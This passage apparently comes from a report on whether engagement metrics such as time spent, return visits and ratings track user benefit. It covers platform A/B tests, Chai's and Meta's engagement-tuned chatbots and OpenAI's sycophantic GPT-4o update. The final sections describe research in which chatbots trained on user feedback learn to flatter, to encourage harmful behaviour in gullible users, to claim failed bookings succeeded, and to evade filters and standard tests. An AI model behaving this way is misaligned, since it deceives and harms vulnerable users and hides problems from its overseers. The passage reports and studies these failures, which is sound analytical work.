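Delaying a user's goodbye adds minutes without helping the user, so the mechanism is causal. If the company wants to help users and reads the extra minutes as a sign that it does, it is mistaken. If it wants revenue and knows that users gain nothing, the metric may be working as intended. In that case, the only people misled are outsiders who take long sessions as evidence of benefit, such as investors or regulators. For them the failure is also adversarial, because the company is gaming the metric.

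The audit doesn't show which description fits. The five apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or other purchases, so their makers have a motive to keep people talking. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation and focuses on wellness, shows that a companion app can let people leave. But De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote the tactics into the chatbots' instructions or the models learned them in training. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and some users may have chosen a clingy character for the drama.

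Records of how a company tested its farewells would be better evidence. If a team compared replies only by how many minutes users stayed, it may not have known that users gained nothing, and better measurement could correct the mistake. If it also saw survey results showing no benefit and still kept the reply with the most minutes, it was exploiting its users and would need some reason other than better data to stop.

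## Do return visits correct what time spent gets wrong?

A chatbot that delays a goodbye can add a minute to a conversation, and autoplay can add an hour to an evening, but neither can easily make someone open the app again next month. By then the person remembers how earlier visits went, has had time to think and can go elsewhere, so a disappointed user probably won't keep coming back for a year. If so, a company could avoid much of the harm from optimizing time spent by counting return visits instead.

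*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models this idea formally. A user's rate of return rises when recommendations are worth more to them than a fixed threshold, and falls when they are worth less. If the recommendations regularly fall short, the rate drops to zero and the user leaves. Return visits track benefit in this model because it assumes that benefit is what brings people back.

In August 2025, OpenAI made a similar argument about ChatGPT in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for*, which rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. It says OpenAI cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it thinks this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI repeated in its January 2026 advertising principles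 that it doesn't optimize for time spent.

Counting visits instead of time spent removes one bad incentive, which is to prolong each visit. If one version of a chatbot solves a problem in three minutes and another takes thirty, both get credit for one visit.

### Four changes that looked different later

The best evidence for retention comes from changes that looked bad at first and good later, or the reverse.

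| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to a system that ranked by clicks | Views down 20% at once | Retention up in the long term |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook uses fewer quality scores for some users | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity down after two years |
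| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |

YouTube's move away from clicks isn't strictly a reversal, because clicks and watch time disagreed from the start. YouTube reported in 2012 that views fell when it added watch time, but the time people spent watching rose immediately. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares ranking by clicks to suggesting a TV show because many people briefly flipped to the channel. In a 2021 post, YouTube gave the example of a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on videos of fans talking about it, adding a click with each failed attempt. Cunningham and colleagues cite this post for the long-term rise in retention, but it gives no figure for that rise.

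The evidence on tabloid videos is also less consistent than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues take the fall and recovery in watch time from a book that quotes Goodrow, who spent over a decade building YouTube's recommender. In the 2021 post, Goodrow says only that demoting such videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Both accounts can be true, but 0.5% is a loss in one and a gain in the other, so one of them may contain a mistake.

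In Facebook's test of quality scores, the largest early effects came from switching off the scores for clickbait and for "ad farms". People saw more posts for a while, then used Facebook less. But Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies often keep updating one side of a long experiment, so a two-year test may not compare the same two products throughout. If Facebook kept improving its quality scores for everyone else, the later drop in use would partly reflect scores that didn't exist when the test began.

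The notification test comes closest to measuring benefit, since Facebook claims in the title of its account that user satisfaction rose along with use. Instagram made a similar change. Its earlier model chose notifications by how likely people were to tap them, which can favour people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a newer model that estimates how much difference each notification makes. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

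### Why an effect can change sign

People respond to a change in their feed immediately but take longer to change how often they open the app. According to Sigerson and colleagues, ranking changes on social media affect daily active users with a half-life of about a month, which means that half of the eventual effect has appeared after a month. If the rest arrives in the same way, then

effect after t days = final effect × (1 − 0.5^(t/30))

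Suppose an app demotes clickbait. Sessions immediately become 0.5% shorter, but the number of sessions eventually rises by 1% as people learn to trust the recommendations.

| Time since the change | Number of sessions | Session length | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | +0.15% | −0.5% | −0.35% |
| 14 days | +0.28% | −0.5% | −0.22% |
| 30 days | +0.50% | −0.5% | 0 |
| 90 days | +0.88% | −0.5% | +0.38% |

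In this example, the change in total time switches sign, while the number of sessions rises from the beginning, so return visits are the better guide. But after a week, sessions have risen by only 15% of the eventual 1%. Detecting a rise that small would take about 45 times as many users as detecting the full 1%.

Some effects on return visits take even longer to appear. YouTube tested more varied recommendations on its home page for over four months, and the increase in the number of people who watched at least one video a day kept growing. Subscribers may not decide whether to stay with a service until their renewal comes up.

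### How rare are reversals?

Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop didn't consider reversals a common problem. They thought published work overstates them because surprising results are more interesting. Microsoft could not find an experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. But that is a strict standard, because it excludes a gain that turns into a loss too small for the test to confirm.

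The 95% agreement at Netflix is weaker evidence that reversals are rare than it seems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's average effect over 63 days, and counted a version as worth launching if its effect was positive and statistically significant. Their percentages imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 versions.

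| | Launch after 63 days | Don't launch after 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after 14 days | 62 | 17 |
| Don't launch after 14 days | 34 | 887 |

The decisions agree for about 950 versions, but neither rule would launch 887 of them. A company that never launched anything would agree with the 63-day decision about 90% of the time. Of the 96 versions worth launching based on the 63-day data, the rule based on early data would have launched 62, or 65%. But it would not have launched any version that turned out to be significantly harmful.

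The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes agreement more likely. If a version raised the metric by 1% for 14 days and lowered it by 0.2% for the next 49, the average would still be slightly positive. Two months may also be too short to see the kind of reversal Facebook reported after one year and after two.

Short tests may still be the right choice for Netflix. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company would need to run about 53% more tests to get the same total gains from two-week tests as from two-month tests. Shortening the tests could let it run many more than that, if it has enough good ideas to test.

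Reversals can be rare overall but common for certain kinds of change. Sigerson and colleagues give as examples changes to the quality or relevance of content, some pricing experiments, and changes to games that extract more money at first but drive players away. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 tests a year, of which 200 change how it scores content quality. If effects reverse in 30% of those 200 and in 0.5% of the rest, only about 1% of all tests show a reversal, but a manager deciding whether to demote clickbait faces a 30% chance of one. The platform would also have over a hundred reversals a year and could publish the most striking ones.

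The choice of which tests to continue can hide reversals. A company that stops every test in which watch time falls during the first three weeks will never see watch time recover. YouTube saw a recovery only because it kept demoting tabloid videos. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, so the view that reversals are rare rests largely on the experience of people who run these tests. These people have seen far more experiments than outsiders have, but most of those experiments were short.

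### Other reasons to come back

If early engagement always matched later engagement, a company could predict long-term use from short tests. It would still need separate evidence that people who keep using the product benefit from it.

There is some evidence that return visits correct what time spent gets wrong. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers about individual posts correlated with long-term retention. The result depended on how the platforms worded the survey question and defined retention, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for it.

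Return visits are also a poor measure of how much someone benefits. In the model of an impulsive and a reflective self, a user whose benefit had fallen from 5 to 1 still opened the app. If a rival app had offered a benefit of 3, the user would already have left. Where people have no good alternative, a company can take away most of the benefit without losing visits.

People also return out of habit. Allcott (2019) reports that people who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections used it much less once they could return, and valued it less. Some of their earlier visits were probably habitual. They may also have discovered during the break that they could do without Facebook, in which case they had been returning because they overestimated its benefit.

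People may also return to a service because it holds their saved data. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) studied how people return to images and links they have saved on Pinterest. They changed part of the recommender to favour items that people were likely to save and revisit. In a two-month test with 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1%. Someone who goes back to a saved recipe and cooks it has benefited. But someone with years of saved recipes may also stay with Pinterest even if another site would suggest better ones, because moving the collection is too much work.

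Jiang and colleagues found that people who went back to a saved item sooner were active on more days in the following month. They warn that active people may simply come back sooner. Wang and colleagues found a link between longer sessions and faster returns at all nine session lengths they tested, and it may have the same explanation. If so, return visits aren't independent evidence that long sessions are good for people.

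Dependence is a particular concern for chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that in rare cases GPT-4o had failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Someone who depends on ChatGPT for comfort may return every day, and a metric based on daily visits would count that as a success. Visits may also fall because the help worked, for example after ChatGPT helps someone through a bad month. Bad advice may even bring someone back the next day to ask again, although people eventually returned to Bing less often after its results got worse.

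A company that relies on return visits can therefore reject an improvement. Roose and colleagues described how Facebook demoted posts that users would call "bad for the world", then weakened the demotion because people were opening the app less often. They may have done so because they had lost something they valued, or because the feed had become less compulsive. The lost visits might also have come back, as watch time did at YouTube. Facebook would have needed a longer test to see whether visits recovered, and a measure of benefit to know whether the lost visits had benefited users.

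### Why wellbeing surveys rarely settle it

A company could survey people about their wellbeing, but it would need a very large sample to detect the effect of a ranking change, because the ranking affects only part of what people see in an app, and the app is only part of their lives. Even leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations. If a new ranking did a tenth as much good, the effect would be 0.006 standard deviations. By the earlier sample-size formula, the company would need about 436,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

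Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about their wellbeing and found no difference between the groups. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could reliably detect only effects of about 0.018 standard deviations or more. The ranking change could therefore have improved or harmed wellbeing by a quarter as much as a six-week break from Facebook improved it, without the survey reliably detecting it. An effect that small could still matter across a billion users.

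Companies have more success with narrower questions. An internal Instagram study described by Cunningham and colleagues found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, but didn't change general wellbeing. Another Instagram experiment found that product changes made bullying less severe, though no less common. One platform said it could reduce how often strangers made unwanted contact with teenagers, but found it hard to improve the teenagers' overall wellbeing. These measures are easier to connect to a product, but the company still has to judge how much each problem matters in people's lives.

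### What a company would have to measure

YouTube has tried to separate worthwhile time from the rest. Fortune (2019) reported that the company wanted a measure of "quality watch time" but hadn't decided how it would work. In its 2021 post, YouTube described "valued watchtime", which includes only videos that viewers rate four or five stars. A model predicts ratings for viewers who don't give one, and YouTube keeps some real ratings out of the model's training to check the predictions. YouTube recognizes that the measure has limits, because someone may be very satisfied with a video that YouTube doesn't want to recommend, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat.

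Companies can also ask users about a whole session. One platform recommended this to Cunningham and colleagues as a compromise between asking about single posts and asking about life in general. But some companies ask at the start of the next session, so they never hear from people who don't return. Suppose 80 of 100 users are satisfied and 90% of them come back, while only 40% of the 20 disappointed users do. The company hears from 72 satisfied and 8 disappointed users and concludes that 90% are satisfied, not 80%. If more of the disappointed users leave for good, the reported satisfaction rate rises. The company should also contact users outside the app.

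A company can detect small effects on wellbeing by combining tests of similar changes. Detecting an average effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 157,000 people per group. Sixteen tests with 10,000 people per group would provide enough. Combining them reveals only the average effect, so the company should group changes it expects to work the same way, such as different methods of demoting clickbait. It should keep some of these tests running for a year or more and question people who have left as well as those who still visit.

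If a type of change raises return visits without improving the answers, the company can test why people are coming back. To test whether stored data keeps them, it could give a random half of users an easy way to move their saved items to a rival service. If those users visit less than the other half and are at least as satisfied, some had been staying because it was hard to move. To test whether habit brings people back, the company could pay a random group to take a month off, as in the Facebook experiment, and then ask those who stay away whether they miss the product.

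## What happened when chatbots were tuned for engagement?

Chai and Meta set out to make chatbots more engaging and largely succeeded. OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's training in April 2025 and withdrew the resulting model within days. The three companies' published accounts describe how engagement rose but include no measure of whether users were better off.

### Picking the reply that keeps people talking

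Chai runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company made these chats longer without paying anyone to judge replies. The chatbot was far weaker than today's.

The researchers labelled past replies automatically from what users did next. One rule counted a reply as good if the user wrote back, and another counted it as good unless the user pressed a button to get a different reply. They used millions of these labels to train a reward model, a small model that predicts whether a new reply would earn the good label. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. Choosing from eight candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by another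 6.9%, but users had to wait longer, and each extra second shortened conversations by about 3%.

According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30% in A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users. In the detailed results, however, the largest increase in length is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The text also has an X in place of several numbers, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

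The retention figure comes from a test in which separate groups of new users each kept the same version for 30 days. The changes below are relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

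The first version had the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. A company that chose by conversation length would have picked it and ended the month with 14% fewer active users than with the third version. The stated errors on the retention figures are about 4.5 points each, too small to easily explain that gap.

If retention is the goal and conversation length the metric, this looks like a causal failure. People write back to replies they enjoyed, but also to replies that confused them or asked a question. Choosing replies that get an answer therefore lengthens some conversations without giving people a reason to return. Irvine and colleagues didn't examine what the chosen replies had in common, so this explanation is a guess.

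Irvine and colleagues also had trouble with the average itself, because a few very long conversations could swing it. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The longest 1.2% therefore contained more than twice as many messages as the shortest half. To limit their effect, they counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. This made the metric steadier, but it excluded the conversations in which an extremal failure would be most likely.

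Chai asked users for star ratings on 5% of replies, but 84% of the ratings gave the top mark, so they did little to separate good replies from very good ones. A reward model trained to predict the top mark barely changed conversation length. Nobody asked users whether the extra time was worth it, or how they were doing after a month. The rise in retention may mean that the characters became better company, or that more people formed a habit.

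### Meta's loop

Chai used its reward model only to choose among replies, while Meta used reward models to change the chatbot itself repeatedly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the last eight on the public after the product's launch in July 2024. The stated goal was to raise engagement. Each round went as follows.

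1. Meta samples recent conversations, removes private or unsafe material, and limits each character to 3% of the sample so that popular ones don't dominate.
2. Annotators compare pairs of replies and pick the more engaging one. Meta trains reward models on their choices. It also trains models to predict what users will do, such as write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.
3. The chatbot writes several replies to each sampled message. Meta trains it to imitate the ones that score highest, then applies reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.
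4. Meta runs a seven-day A/B test of the new version against the current one. Conversations with the released version supply data for the next round.

The A/B test has two main measures:

breadth = average share of days on which a user was active

depth = average amount of use among people who used the product at all

Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose 100 people have access to a chatbot for a day. Of these, 25 send 30 messages each, 25 send 10 each and the rest send none, so depth is 20 messages per active user. If a new version drives away ten of the lighter users, depth rises to 22.5, even though nobody sends more messages and the total falls from 1,000 to 900. Meta needs to measure breadth as well, which falls from 50% to 40%.

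The table gives the results for the eight public versions. The last two columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's, on conversations from the public and from internal testers. A figure of 50% means no preference.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, public chats | Preferred, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
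| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both measures. Nie and colleagues count seven, but their own figures show that V8's breadth fell slightly. Luck explains little of the largest gains, since V13's rise in depth, for example, has a margin of error of only about 2 points. Novelty could explain more, because people may spend a week exploring a character's new manner and then lose interest.

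Some of the gains probably reflect real improvements. V9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. The share of replies that wrongly refused a harmless request fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15, which presumably helped people who wanted to chat with a character such as a pirate. Other abilities got worse. The model's score on one programming test fell from 70% in V8 to 56% in V14, the version with the largest gain in breadth. Few people ask these characters for code, so the A/B test was unlikely to detect the loss.

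### When the score rose and engagement fell

V12 had the highest reward-model score on public conversations of any version, yet engagement breadth did not change and engagement depth fell. Nie and colleagues explain that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. Here the reward score was the metric for engagement, whereas the rest of this report covers engagement as a metric for user benefit.

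Their tests of the reward models support this. A model trained on annotators' choices up to mid-October 2024 agreed with the annotators on 72% of October's comparisons of recorded conversations, but on only 56% of November's. For live chats, agreement fell from 64% to 51%, close to chance. Adding the November data to the training brought agreement back to 73% for recorded conversations and 63% for live chats. Meta released V12 on 25 November, so unless it had retrained its reward model just beforehand, the scores would have been of little use for judging the newest conversations.

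The loss suggests an extremal failure rather than a regressional one, because a score that was only noisy should still have brought some gain on average. But the loss in depth was barely statistically significant, and if the true effect were zero, noise would explain it nearly as well.

Nie and colleagues also report a spike in emojis around V12, but their results table doesn't show one. Emojis appeared in 16.7% of V12's replies, compared with 20.2% of V10's. In a separate experiment, they hid all emojis from the reward model, and the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps because it was imitating earlier messages in each conversation. A habit can therefore spread during training even when it is hidden from the reward model.

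After V12, Meta treated a reward-model preference above 65% as a warning sign. That rule would have flagged V11 and V14, which were among the most successful versions. V12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two scores, compared with 11 points for V14. There is only one failure to learn from, so nobody can say how large a gap is too large.

Meta caught the problem because it could check the reward score against real engagement. It reports no similar check of engagement against benefit.

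The models that predicted users' behaviour had a different weakness. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. This is a causal failure, because the end of a conversation prompts both the pleasantries and the thumbs-up. Adding pleasantries elsewhere doesn't make a reply better. Meta kept these models out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help choose replies for the chatbot to imitate.

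### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in reinforcement learning. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

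OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' ratings and also changed memory and the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

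As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on expected ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 on the main signal and 9 on expected ratings.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Neither reply has changed, but training now favours the flattering one. A company that tried the smaller weight first would have seen no problem.

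Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

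The A/B test was a weaker check than it may have seemed. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. The model had also been trained on these ratings, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups by agreeing with people would do well in both training and the test.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the incident on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither this statement nor the second mentions return visits.

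According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success for ChatGPT. A version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because people came back more often. The team responsible for the model's behaviour warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it to protect engagement. OpenAI later went back to the March version, which was also sycophantic.

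The two accounts are mostly compatible, since people who liked the update may also have returned more. But they disagree on what the testers said. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style, while the Times reports that the testers named the problem.

Agreeing with users can raise ratings and visits without helping them, so the mechanism is causal on either account. As with chatbots that delay goodbyes, whether OpenAI was also exploiting its users depends on what its managers knew about the source of the gains. The failure may also have been partly extremal, if a little validation is good for people and a lot is not. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its published account doesn't separate their effects. Retraining the model with a different change left out each time could separate them.

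The Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update can't explain all of these cases, because it was in use for less than a week and worrying reports had reached OpenAI's chief executive by March. Case reports also don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if it had caused every one of these crises, they would not have noticeably changed average ratings or return rates.

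### Does flattery bring people back?

The Times account implies that sycophancy raised return visits, but HH may have differed from its rivals in other ways. Experiments can isolate the effect of sycophancy by varying nothing else.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One treated what they had done as reasonable and the other as unjustified. People who got the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, so the replies people preferred could make the conflict worse.

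But much of the difference may come from people disliking the other chatbot, which took the opposite side and told them they had behaved badly. A chatbot that takes no side would be a more useful comparison.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made that comparison between January and April 2026. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

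In another experiment, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters with one of the three over three weeks. People normally preferred to take such matters to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

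These effects are small, and the topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, were ones where unthinking agreement could do harm. Agreement may matter less when someone wants help with a spreadsheet. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were limited to people with few social ties, so a company couldn't prevent them by protecting only its loneliest users.

Neither study measured whether people came back of their own accord. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid people to complete 12 scheduled sessions. People may enjoy agreement for three weeks and then find it hollow, or may stop trusting a chatbot whose praise led to a bad decision. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to more or less agreeable chatbots for several months, then comparing how often they returned and how their decisions turned out.

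### Choosing versions by retention

If sycophancy does raise return visits, a company can end up with a sycophantic chatbot without ever training for return visits. Each update changes the chatbot's behaviour in many small ways, some of them unintended. If the company keeps only the updates that raise retention in tests, changes that raise retention will accumulate, including unintended increases in sycophancy.

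Suppose each update changes helpfulness and empty agreement by independent random amounts, both drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. Equal gains in either raise retention by the same amount. The table shows the total change from testing 100 updates, in standard deviations of a single update's effect.

| The company releases an update if | Updates released | Helpfulness | Empty agreement |
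|---|---|---|---|
| Retention rises | 50 | +28 | +28 |
| Retention rises and empty agreement doesn't | 12 or 13 | +14 | −6 |
| Helpfulness rises | 50 | +40 | 0 |

Under the first rule, empty agreement grows as fast as helpfulness, although nobody wanted it and no training signal rewarded it. If it is easier to change than helpfulness, it grows faster. For example, if updates vary twice as much in empty agreement as in helpfulness, empty agreement grows four times as fast.

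Companies can also use A/B tests to choose training methods, not only finished models. Meta switched from one kind of reinforcement learning to another after the new one raised engagement breadth by 1.5% in an A/B test. Every later version inherited whatever that method encouraged.

Such selection is limited because a test that ends in a decision to keep or drop an update provides at most one bit of information, whereas training can use a score on every reply. A few dozen tests a year probably can't teach a chatbot an elaborate strategy for keeping users, but they can still shift a simple trait such as warmth or agreeableness, particularly if engineers notice which updates win and propose more like them.

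Companies also don't choose updates by retention alone. OpenAI listed automated tests, expert testers and safety checks alongside its A/B tests. A good second test changes the outcome, as the middle row of the table shows, but the test has to measure the right trait and the company has to be willing to reject an update that users like. OpenAI's release process met neither condition in April 2025.

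In the example, the second test halves the gain in helpfulness, because the company must reject many helpful updates that are also more agreeable. A company under pressure to grow may not want to accept the smaller gain. In October 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and OpenAI aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

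OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block updates over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good. To judge whether this works, outsiders would need to know how many updates OpenAI has rejected despite users liking them.

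## Can a system learn to exploit its users without being told to?

A chatbot or recommender can learn to exploit its users if training rewards it for influencing them, even if nobody at the company wants that. Gaming usually involves people with their own aims, such as publishers who write for the ranking formula, but a trained system can game a metric without having any aim. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, and a reply can score highly by helping the user or by exploiting the user's weaknesses.

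Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings out of ten. Of every 100 users, 98 prefer honest advice, and the other two give their highest ratings when the chatbot encourages them to do something harmful.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 98 | Rating from the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 3 | 9 | 3.12 |
| Encourages only the two | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

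The chatbot scores highest by singling out the two users. It can do this only if something in the conversation shows who they are, but people reveal a lot about themselves when they ask for advice.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward in training. The system may not learn to do it, for example because it has too little data. They stress that designers remain responsible for what the system learns.

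### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn from ratings alone to exploit users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated roughly 128,000 situations for simulated users to bring to the chatbot. Language models also simulated the users and rated each conversation from the user's point of view, so no real people took part.

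The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make replies from the first group more likely and those from the second less likely, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
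| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives better ratings after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Reveals a political leaning through a question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

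The original model gave few harmful replies, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B.

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy conversations, so they repeated that experiment with a mixture of users, some of whom were "gameable", meaning that harmful influence could get them to give positive feedback. The gameable users' descriptions suggested gullibility or overreliance on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence.

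Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It treated gameable users about as badly as when they were much more common. The user descriptions didn't have to mention gullibility, because the chatbot could detect other differences between the users.

In an online post with the same title, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable users matters more than their share of all users, because a model needs enough examples to learn from. If they are right, a popular chatbot could learn to target a very rare kind of user. In a service with 500 million users, one in 10,000 is 50,000 people.

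### Why averages and spot checks miss it

In the example with ratings out of ten, singling out two users in 100 raises the average rating from 7.92 to 8.02, which looks like a small improvement. A company that measured average wellbeing instead could also miss the harm, just as it could miss harm to its heaviest users. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no gameable users.

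Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users, and it scored no differently from the original model. The test questions probably contained none of the signs that marked a user as gameable, so the chatbot answered as it would for anyone else. A better test would send the same request twice and change only what the user reveals about themselves, but the tester would have to guess which details matter.

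### Safeguards that only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into the training. This did little to reduce harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a company relying on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped but didn't solve the problem, and none of the versions they tried was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful replies. But among the milder replies it let through, more encouragement still earned higher ratings, and the chatbot extended that pattern to extreme cases.

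In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then switched tactics, as human adversaries do, and learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Reading the chatbot's stated reasons may not help much either. When the researchers had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is weak evidence of whether the chatbot was exploiting anyone.

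### Are the simulated users too easily led?

Real people may be much harder to exploit than the simulated users. The experiment assumed that some users reward harmful advice, and it gave the chatbot consistent signs of who those users were. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so no user returned later to complain. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic.

They reply that only a small minority of real users would have to give such feedback. People like to hear that they are right, and they may rate advice before its consequences appear. The booking setting doesn't depend on gullibility, since no user could see that the tool had failed. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training models on human evaluators' judgments led the models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions.

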